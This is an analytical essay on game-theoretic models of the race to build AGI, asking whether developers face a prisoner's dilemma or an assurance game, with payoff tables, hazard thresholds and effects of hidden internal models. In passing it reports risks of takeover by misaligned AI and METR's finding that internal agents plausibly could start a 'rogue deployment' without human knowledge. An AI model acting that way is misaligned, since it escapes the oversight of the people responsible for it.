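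Competition can also make each racer more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

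This result is disturbing, but a negative expected value doesn't determine which game the firms are in. It compares achieving AGI with not achieving it, while a firm deciding whether to slow down has to compare winning the race with letting someone else win. If all its rivals slowed down, the firm could put more into safety, which might make AGI worth building. Its choice between using the extra time for safety and taking the lead would again be the choice between R and T.

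### The case for an assurance game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman turn the usual argument for racing against itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to ensure their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three consequences:

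- A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent for good might attack data centers or chip factories first, and start a war.
- An AI system able to overpower a great power's military could overpower the state that built it. The rapid growth in capability needed for a decisive advantage is also where theory puts the risk of losing control highest.
- Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people directing it enormous power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

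So the more decisive the prize, the more dangerous it is to pursue. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather not build superintelligence if it believed the other wouldn't. They illustrate this with payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, for which the assurance threshold is only 11 percent. (Their table gives these values only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Read in the usual order, it makes restraint dominant.)

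An example elsewhere in the same paper points to a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is 90 percent confident that it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control of its own. Building one means a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and holding back means a 20 percent chance, so it builds. Given the 10 percent risk from building, it would hold back only if it thought China at least 90 percent likely to do the same. Adding the risks of war and domestic tyranny would lower the threshold, to 60 percent if building were 40 percent likely to end in ruin. Even so, cooperation looks much easier in the stipulated table than in this example.

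Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on what states want. If only survival counts, winning the race can't be better than a world in which nobody races, so any risk of ruin puts T below R. But a state that also values supremacy for its own sake might still race. With a 10 percent risk of ruin, it would race against a restrained rival if it valued supremacy more than a ninth as much as survival. Katzke and Futerman therefore have a good reply to advocates of racing who say they want only security, but a weaker one to anybody who wants to win.

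Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, reach an assurance game in stages.

| Stage | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Their list of risks includes takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical alignment directly removes only the first. Laws and institutions have to deal with much of the rest, and they adapt slowly. A race also shortens the time available for safety research. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level before stronger ones replace them.

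All this lowers P from 2 to 1, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until T changes too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower T because they doubt that a small lead would bring domination. They think a developer might need to be many levels of capability ahead. Rivals could erase a smaller lead by stealing the leader's models, training their own systems on its outputs or sabotaging its data centers. An explosion in AI research done by AI might produce a larger lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody stays in control.

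They could also have lowered T, because most of the risks they describe apply to a developer racing alone too. The rise in R from 3 to 5 is more questionable. It reflects benefits such as joint safety research and less military tension, which two developers might not get if each slows down without working with the other. If R stays at 3 and T is unchanged, restraint only ties with racing when the rival restrains, and no level of assurance makes restraint strictly better.

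Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of their numbers, not the sizes, so the one-third threshold in the last row, which depends on the sizes, isn't meaningful. They also take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one side's racing encourages the other to race. A game with a single simultaneous choice can't represent that effect.

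### Where one game turns into the other

Roussel and colleagues put both games in one model and calculate where the boundary lies. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. If both pause, the contest goes on and one of them still wins, but safely. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage, with 0 meaning parity.
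- The winner's advantage W runs from 0 to 1. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both. Each gets −C, and C can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty σ determines how much a lead counts. When σ is close to zero, even a tiny lead guarantees victory.
- The safety level s is the probability that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

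Only the winner's safety level matters, because the race stops when somebody wins. A state's expected payoff is therefore

Pr(win)[s − (1 − s)C] + Pr(lose)[s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s′ is the rival's safety level. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a paused rival is worth an extra 0.15 of capability, the amount of safety that the racer gives up. At parity, with σ = 0.1, a lone racer wins 82 percent of the time.

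Write ℓ for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and k for (1 − s)/σ. A state does better to pause

- against a paused rival, if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−k))ℓ − 1
- against a racing rival, if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^k − 1)ℓ − 1.

The leader and the laggard have different values of ℓ, so the two conditions give four thresholds. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the conditions simplify to C ≥ 5.18Wℓ − 1 and C ≥ 19.7Wℓ − 1.

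In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states (W = 1 and ℓ = ½), both race whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and between equals it is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to match the other. They call this world Trust, and it is an assurance game. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, both pause whatever the other does. In Trust, the confidence each state needs that the other will pause falls quickly as C rises, from 79 percent at C = 2 to 48 percent at C = 3.

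Reducing the winner's advantage makes pausing easier. At W = 0.7, the boundaries drop to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 also makes pausing easier, lowering the boundaries to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in the formulas somebody always wins, and a larger σ only makes the winner harder to predict. The result is therefore better evidence about contests with an uncertain winner than about a technology that might never arrive.

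The 15 percent risk from racing comes from surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. An older survey found a 31 percent risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They estimate the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent. But the model depends on how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, and general forecasts about advanced AI don't separate the risks of each. The model also assumes that a pause removes the danger entirely.

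The 15 percent of safety that a racer gives up also determines how much speed it gains. If s is 0.95 instead of 0.85, racing becomes safer but less effective, and the Trust world runs from 2.9 to 5.2 between equals. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma under a wider range of beliefs about C.

No survey has measured C. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly perceive it as high, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but a person can be very concerned and still put C at 1. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, and they suggest adding a third choice, in which a state gives more attention to safety while continuing development. That choice would be closer to pacing than a complete pause is.

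### When the leader would pause and the laggard would race

When one player is ahead, the two no longer face the same payoffs. The leader has less need to cut corners, and the laggard has little hope of winning without cutting them. Roussel and colleagues use the name "Subversion" for the world in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

This example uses their formulas, with Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 2. The leader's payoff comes first.

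| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does, as in a harmony game. The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

A leader that pauses while the laggard races loses much of its advantage, winning 62 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent if both made the same choice. Its pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent, from 15 percent if both raced. No assurance from the leader would persuade the laggard to pause, since the laggard already expects the leader to pause.

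The laggard would match the leader's pause only if its payoffs changed. It would pause if it thought C was above 3.6 or, with C still at 2, if the loser of a safe race could expect a little over a third of what the winner got.

A smaller lead produces a different mismatch. At Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the laggard still races whatever the leader does. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but it isn't far enough ahead to pause alone, so both race. An outside observer would see the same behavior as in a prisoner's dilemma, although the leader's preferences are different. Roussel and colleagues include such cases in Preemption, which is why they warn that Preemption and the prisoner's dilemma are not identical.

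In this model, pausing alone can be in the leader's interest only when its lead is large compared with the speed gained by cutting corners. With σ = 0.1 and the same 15 percent risk, Subversion first becomes possible at a gap of about 0.13, slightly below the 0.15 a lone racer gains. So a leader that knows its lead is shrinking has reason to be less patient than its current position suggests.

### Confident developers, and companies instead of states

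Most of these payoffs are the modelers' assumptions. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, choose numbers to illustrate arguments they have made in prose, while the Rand model and Roussel and colleagues leave the decisive quantities open. Nobody has shown by measurement that the AI race is either game. In all of these models, a prisoner's dilemma requires a large advantage from racing alone and a modest added risk of disaster, while an assurance game requires a small advantage and a large added risk.

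Which game the AI race is also depends on what restraint means. In *The Manhattan Trap*, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a state that trusts its rival has no fear of losing. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, the contest continues at a safer pace and somebody still comes second, so a developer that dreads second place has a reason to race even against a restrained rival. Pacing, which is restraint of this second kind, may be easier to agree to than a complete stop, but it leaves developers with more temptation to race.

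Developers also have to judge their own safety, and they may overestimate it. The earlier illustration with d1 = 0.4 and d2 = 0.5 was an assurance game. If each developer accepts these figures but believes the risk would be only 10 percent if it raced alone, its own T rises from 48 to 72, above the unchanged R of 50. Each developer then thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each agrees that its rival's racing would be very dangerous.

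The effect is just as strong in Roussel and colleagues' model. In a winner-take-all race between equals, a developer that put the risk of racing at full speed at 15 percent would match a rival's pause only if C were above 1.6. If it put the risk at 5 percent, C would have to be above 6.8.

A developer with such confidence can also argue that racing is the responsible choice, because a careful developer reduces the danger by beating a careless rival that would otherwise win. This argument may be correct for one developer but not for both, since at most one of them is the safer. If both believe it, the race is more dangerous than either expects. Evidence about a developer's safety practices could therefore change the game by correcting that developer's own estimate of T, as well as by reassuring its rivals.

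In most of the assurance models, the players are states. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries control how fast their companies move, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country's policy emerges from many smaller contests inside it. A frontier developer, by contrast, answers to investors, may face several competitors at home and can go bankrupt. The heads of rival companies have recently called for restraint, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) warns that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

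Bankruptcy limits what a company, considered only as a business, can lose. If a catastrophe and losing a winner-take-all race would each leave it worthless, then C is 0 in Roussel and colleagues' terms. Two equal companies that reasoned this way would be in a prisoner's dilemma, however many other people the catastrophe harmed. They would match each other's restraint only if W were below 0.39, meaning that coming second was worth more than 61 percent of coming first.

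Second place might be worth that much in some markets. In *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue will be a shared problem. Executives would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, so their own C may be far higher than their company's. Whether a company is in an assurance game could then depend on who decides and how much freedom investors allow them.

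Governments can alter a company's payoffs more easily than they can alter another state's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* identifies two ways to do this: making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment, and sharing the prize so that they gain less by deploying first. Liability works only for disasters that leave a solvent company to sue. For larger disasters, governments would have to change a company's commercial incentives mainly by sharing the prize or imposing penalties beforehand.

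## What changes when the race unfolds over time?

In a game played once, neither player can respond to what the other does. Frontier developers release new models every few months and watch each other's releases, so each can hold back as long as its rivals do and speed up when they do. This ability to respond can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

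Suppose A and B repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, with no fixed end. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a low value can reflect impatience or a high chance that there will be no next round.

Suppose also that each developer has only two plans. It can always race, or it can restrain until its rival races and then race in every later round, which game theorists call a grim trigger. If both use the grim trigger, each gets R in every round. If A always races against B's grim trigger, A gets T once and P from then on. A stream that pays x now and y in every later round is worth the same as a steady (1 − δ)x + δy per round, so restraint is at least as good for A when

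R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, δ must be at least 1/3. At δ = 0.5, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | B restrains until A races | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains until B races** | 4, 4 | 1, 3.5 |
| **A always races** | 3.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The repeated game is an assurance game, although each round is still a prisoner's dilemma. T has fallen from 5 to 3.5 because B cooperates for only one round with a developer that races. S has risen from 0 to 1 because B can exploit A only once. A should adopt the grim trigger if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to have done the same.

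Skyrms made this point with slightly different payoffs and a 60 percent chance of another round, and traced the idea to Hobbes and Hume. Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he gains by it, and replied that nobody who knew this about him would accept him as a partner again. But this reply works only on someone who believes that the others aren't Fooles themselves. Skyrms therefore concluded that the prospect of future rounds replaces the problem of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with the problem of cooperation in the stag hunt, rather than solving it.

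Patience makes that second problem easier. In this example the assurance threshold is 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which falls from 100 percent at δ = 1/3 to 50 percent at δ = 0.6 and about 11 percent at δ = 0.9. A patient developer can reasonably try restraint on fairly weak evidence, because the many good rounds it gains if it is right outweigh the one bad round it suffers if it is wrong.

The threat behind the grim trigger is less credible than the arithmetic implies. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, note that such plans often fail once the players can renegotiate. After A has raced once, both developers would do better to forgive and start again than to race forever, and if A expects forgiveness, it has less reason not to race. Each round of the repeated game also starts afresh, whereas a developer that raced last year begins this year ahead.

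### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh build that accumulation into *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). The rest of the model has five parts:

- A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the more capable firm sets the frontier.
- The safety threshold is the capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
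- There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, with a hazard λ (its rate per unit of time) that may grow with the distance. A pause above the threshold leaves the danger in place until safety catches up.
- A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.
- Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

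Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed forever. In the pacing profile, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance together at speed g and incur no risk. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses when to wait for it. If the firms are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause. If they are too far above it, waiting is not worthwhile, so they race.

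Two comparisons determine which pattern can last. They are simplest when the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. (For a hazard that rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.)

Profits grow faster when both firms race than when both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this difference, the extra growth is worth the risk to both firms, and they can't sustain permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold.

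The other comparison concerns a leader at the threshold whose rival always races. By pacing, the leader avoids all danger until the rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)α of growth. If the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down even though the rival won't, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

Racing and pacing are both equilibria between the two cutoffs. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

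### The three regions as simple games

The regions look different if the firms must choose one speed at the start and keep it. With the same numbers, a discount rate of 3 and a starting profit of 1 for each firm, a steadily growing profit is worth 1 divided by (3 + hazard − growth rate). This gives the payoffs below, where restraint means pacing at speed g.

| Hazard | R | T | P | S | Game with fixed speeds | Equilibria when firms can respond |
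|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.31 | Deadlock | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | Assurance game | Pacing |

At the lowest hazard the firms are in a deadlock, though it is easy to mistake their behavior for a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have no reason to negotiate an agreement or build trust. The public may strongly disagree with that preference, since a hazard of 0.25 means a 22 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time.

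At 0.9, the ability to respond deters a firm from racing alone, as the grim trigger did in the repeated game. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain pacing if and only if pacing leaves each firm at least as well off, at every point, as racing together would. They need no further condition like δ ≥ 1/3, because in this version a firm immediately sees its rival speed up and joins in before the rival can collect T.

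The result is two equilibria, and both firms prefer the safer one, as in an assurance game. But a firm that is level with its rival needs very little assurance, because it can pace until the rival starts racing and then race too, having lost almost nothing.

A leader takes a bigger risk by pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2 and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival then paces too, the same formulas give 0.370. The leader should therefore pace if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to do the same.

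That threshold rises with the lead. Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, waiting immediately is worse than racing forever, even if the rival is certain to reciprocate. In Roussel and colleagues' one-shot model, a larger lead could make the leader more willing to pause, because it was likely to win anyway. In this model, the leader earns money every day it stays ahead, and waiting gives up that lead.

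At the highest hazard, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, so the situation resembles a harmony game. The resemblance is imperfect because the argument against racing depends on one firm being ahead and able to remove the danger for a while by slowing down. If the firms are exactly tied, one that slows down alone removes no danger, because its rival then sets the frontier. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before firms can see each other's progress, racing together from a tie remains a Nash equilibrium outcome however high the hazard is, so two tied firms could still destroy each other because neither expected the other to stop.

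Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that for some hazards in the middle region, if the firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a continuing risk of disaster.

### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety progress favors pacing, mainly because firms that pace can grow faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs drop from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing becomes possible where a race was previously unavoidable, and at a hazard of 0.9, permanent racing is ruled out. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, since the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that under their assumptions this never outweighs the gain from faster growth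 while pacing. It can still limit the benefit. If risk is proportional to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

Patience matters when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. If the hazard is constant, the cutoffs don't depend on patience. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, patience mattered because the punishment for defecting came a round after the gain.

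A higher hazard also favors pacing, so safety work that lowers the hazard can lead firms to race. Suppose researchers reduce the hazard above the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 without making the threshold rise any faster. Firms that could have paced together with no risk at 0.6 now race, with a 33 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time. An advance that raises the threshold avoids this problem because it lets firms go further without entering the dangerous region.

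In this model, firms that care only about profit will tolerate a lot of danger. Suppose profits grow by 8 percent a year if the firms race together and by 3 percent if they pace together. The firms then can't sustain pacing unless the hazard is at least 5 percent a year, a rate at which disaster is 63 percent likely within twenty years. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that they count only the firms' own lost profits, and that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to everyone else.

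### Progress that rivals can't see

A rival can retaliate only against racing it knows about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that keep each new model internal for a fixed time L. A model starts to earn profits and create risk only when the firm deploys it, which is also when the rival learns of it.

If a firm secretly races, its rival takes L units of time to react. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for as long as both race because the rival can't go faster than full speed. With no lag, racing in secret is worth only P, the payoff from racing together. As the lag grows, its value rises toward T, so firms in the middle region gradually return to the prisoner's dilemma they would face with fixed speeds.

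In the middle region, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the maximum is about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6 it is only 0.09, because pacing is barely better than racing together, so even a small secret lead makes it worthwhile to race. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds at any lag, because T is below R and a firm wouldn't want to race alone even if nobody ever found out.

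Real lags are substantial. Frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues' *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Nobody has estimated how long the lag could be before pacing failed among actual companies, so it's hard to say whether six weeks is too long.

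Withholding a dangerous model from the public can lengthen the lag, even though it looks like restraint. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against such delays unless the developer also slows its research and internal use of the model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the harm comes from what rivals don't know, so a developer could avoid much of it by disclosing an AI system's capabilities without releasing the system. They suggest having evaluators work inside the companies. METR, an evaluation organization, has already had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

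METR's findings also conflict with the assumption that an AI model creates no risk until it is deployed. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. If internal models are dangerous, hidden racing is somewhat less tempting than that assumption implies, because the risk begins before the profits do. It is also worse for everyone else, because they face a danger they can't see.

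A firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can resume development whenever it likes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can't restart once they stop, perhaps because they would have to rebuild their teams and infrastructure. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the frontier can't pass the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology would stay frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

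When firms learn of each other's actions only after a delay, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm wants both to stop but would rather stop second. If the delay is very long, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. If it is short enough, both firms eventually stop, though they may overshoot the ceiling while each waits to confirm what the other is doing.

*Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that suspect their rival would never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. Faster detection has mixed effects when trust is moderate. A unilateral stop becomes more useful because the rival learns of it sooner and can follow. But a firm also loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. A modest improvement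 in detection can therefore make an early stop harder to sustain, while a larger improvement makes it easier again.

### Looser assumptions

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms, but there are more than two frontier developers. A single holdout can push the frontier above the safety threshold and expose everyone to the hazard. Retaliation also becomes less precise, because racing in response to one offender hurts the developers that kept their word. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance per round of mistakenly appearing to race. Cooperation under a grim trigger then lasts about 25 rounds on average between two developers, but only about 10 among five. *Racing to Ruin* is somewhat encouraging, since its ceiling on the frontier extends to any number of firms, each of which stops knowing that the others will see it stop, but the argument requires perfect monitoring of every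 firm.

Assuming that safety progresses at a fixed speed is a bigger simplification. Frontier developers do much of the relevant research themselves, and a developer that slows its capability work can move people and computing power to safety. If pacing raised g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, firms would prefer racing together only at hazards below 0.2, rather than below 0.5. But if researchers need ever more capable models to make progress on safety, slowing down might reduce g. At g = 0.2, the cutoff would rise to 0.8. Each firm is also tempted to leave the expense of safety research to the other, because raising the threshold protects both.

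The model's disaster is also unusually simple, since it ruins both firms completely. If each disaster instead halved both firms' profits and let them continue, a hazard of 0.9 would affect their decision like a hazard of 0.45, and they would race. If a disaster ruined only the firm responsible, the careful firm would survive its rival's mistake and might gain its customers, so it would have more reason to hold back alone. The model's disaster represents human extinction reasonably well, but it is a poor match for most accidents that would come before it.

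### A lead that ends the game

Cooperation in repeated games depends on players being able to retaliate when another defects. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (Situational Awareness, 2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If he is right, a developer or state that falls behind at the critical moment may never be able to retaliate.

The experimental race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has some of this structure. It lasts nine rounds on average, with a prize of 4 in each round and 100 at the end. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, so a player that makes one unsafe choice while the other plays safe is half a step ahead. The other can retaliate by playing unsafe for the rest of the race, but if the first player does the same, the gap never closes.

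In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this quickly undermines cooperation. Suppose that racing alone for one round gives A a probability w of winning permanently, after which it gets 5 in every later round. For A to prefer restraint, δ must now be at least (1/3)/(1 − w). With w = ½, δ must be at least 2/3, and if w is above 2/3, no amount of patience is enough.

If victory is worth more than that, patience strengthens the incentive to race. Suppose the winner gets 10 a round and w is ½. Racing against a grim trigger is then worth 5.5 a round at δ = 0.5 and 5.9 at δ = 0.9, while mutual restraint is worth 4 in both cases.

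Skaperdas and Syropoulos reached a similar conclusion about conflict in general in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (1996). McBride and Skaperdas identify two conditions under which a longer future makes conflict more likely: rivals can't make binding long-term agreements about arms, and a fight changes their relative strength in a way that a settlement doesn't. Peace then means paying for defenses indefinitely, while victory might end that expense. In their laboratory experiment, people chose a risky conflict over a certain settlement more often when the game was more likely to continue. Civil wars and lawsuits fit these conditions, and a race to superintelligence could too. Developers that paced themselves would still have to pay for the chips and staff they needed to resume racing if a rival did.

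A decisive lead removes the effects of repetition and leaves only the one-shot comparison between R and T, so it doesn't by itself make the race a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence defeats or prevents all later ones, and still finds an assurance game if the builder is likely enough to lose control of it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is an assurance game when the chance of doom is above 10 percent. If both developers can see where the race will end and the last stretch is a prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to race at the end, so the threat of future racing can't deter racing in any earlier round. If the last stretch is an assurance game, restraint there is still possible, so cooperation need not unravel.

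It is uncertain whether an early lead would become decisive. In some simulations in RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), technology spreads and the leader has trouble putting new capital to use, so rivals catch up. In others, feedback passes a critical level and even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance. This can happen without AI systems improving themselves, if deployment generates data for better models or profits pay for infrastructure that rivals can't match. A follower gains much more from acting while the gap is small than from trying to stop the leader later. In such a race, a rival that learns of a breakaway only when the new model goes on sale may be too late to retaliate effectively.

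## How much assurance is enough, and what can supply it?

A developer that can't retaliate in time needs to be confident before it slows down. In the assurance game with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down too. If it has several rivals, it needs to be that sure that all of them will.

### Room for a holdout

Suppose A gets the payoffs of mutual restraint only if enough of its rivals restrain, and otherwise does as badly as if they had all raced. Suppose too that A thinks each rival is equally likely to restrain, independently of the others. The table shows the probability that enough rivals restrain if each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, and how high each rival's chance must be for that probability to reach two-thirds.

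| Rivals | How many must restrain | Chance that enough do, at 90% each | Confidence A needs in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 4 | 66% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 71% |
| 4 | 2 | 99.6% | 49% |
| 9 | 9 | 39% | 96% |
| 9 | 8 | 77% | 87% |

Going from one rival to four raises the confidence A needs in each from 67 percent to just over 90 percent. If A can tolerate one holdout among the four, the figure drops to 71 percent, so tolerance for a holdout matters about as much as the number of companies.

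How many holdouts developers can tolerate depends on what the holdouts can do. If one reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe, they can tolerate none. But they may not need assurance about a developer far behind the frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. If this is right, American developers need assurance mainly about one another, at least until a follower gets close enough to take the lead.

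The table's estimates are too pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that rivals decide independently. Rivals often have the same reasons to abandon restraint, such as a sudden advance that makes racing look irresistible. If a single event would tempt all four or none of them, the chance that all four restrain is 90 percent, rather than the 66 percent calculated under independence.

In another respect, the table is too optimistic. It treats each rival's 90 percent as fixed, but the rivals are making the same calculation about A and about each other, so any one developer's doubt gives the others a reason to doubt.

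### How a small doubt spreads

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied players who are slightly unsure which game they are in. Chance picks the payoffs from a range of possibilities, and each player sees them with a small error. With two players and two choices, the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink toward zero, even if both would prefer the other one.

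To see why, suppose mutual restraint is worth 1, restraint while the rival races is worth 0, and racing is worth x whatever the rival does. The assurance threshold is then also x. Each developer estimates x from its own research, and its rival's estimate is equally likely to be a little higher or a little lower.

- A developer whose estimate is above 1 races, because racing looks better than even mutual restraint.
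- A developer whose estimate is just below 1 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is higher. Restraint is then worth about ½ at most, which is less than x, so it races too.
- That gives a developer with a slightly lower estimate the same reason to race, and so on down to ½.
- The argument also runs upward from 0. A developer whose estimate is below 0 restrains whatever its rival does, which reassures a developer with an estimate just above 0, and so on up to ½.

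So if x is 0.6, both developers race and get 0.6, although both know the payoffs almost exactly and could have had 1 each. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson trace this to a lack of common knowledge. Each developer is nearly certain about x, but it has to worry about what its rival thinks it thinks, and far enough along that chain of beliefs is a developer that would race.

Restraint is harder to sustain in larger groups. In the same paper's version for n players, each acts as if every possible number of cooperating partners, from none to all, were equally likely. If restraint works only when everybody joins, it survives only if the threshold is below 1/n, or 20 percent for five developers. If the scheme can tolerate one holdout, the limit for five developers rises to 40 percent. These figures come from a simple case in which everyone's errors follow the same pattern. *Equilibrium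 Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the result to any number of players and choices, and finds that the outcome is still unique but may depend on fine details of the errors.

A larger group can also help if a scheme needs only a fixed number of participants, not everyone. In *Group size as selection device*, De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) consider people who don't know how many others might join. If these people expect a large enough group, they all join, because a few enthusiasts will take part regardless and draw in the undecided. A fund for shared safety research might grow this way, but restraint that one company can ruin would not.

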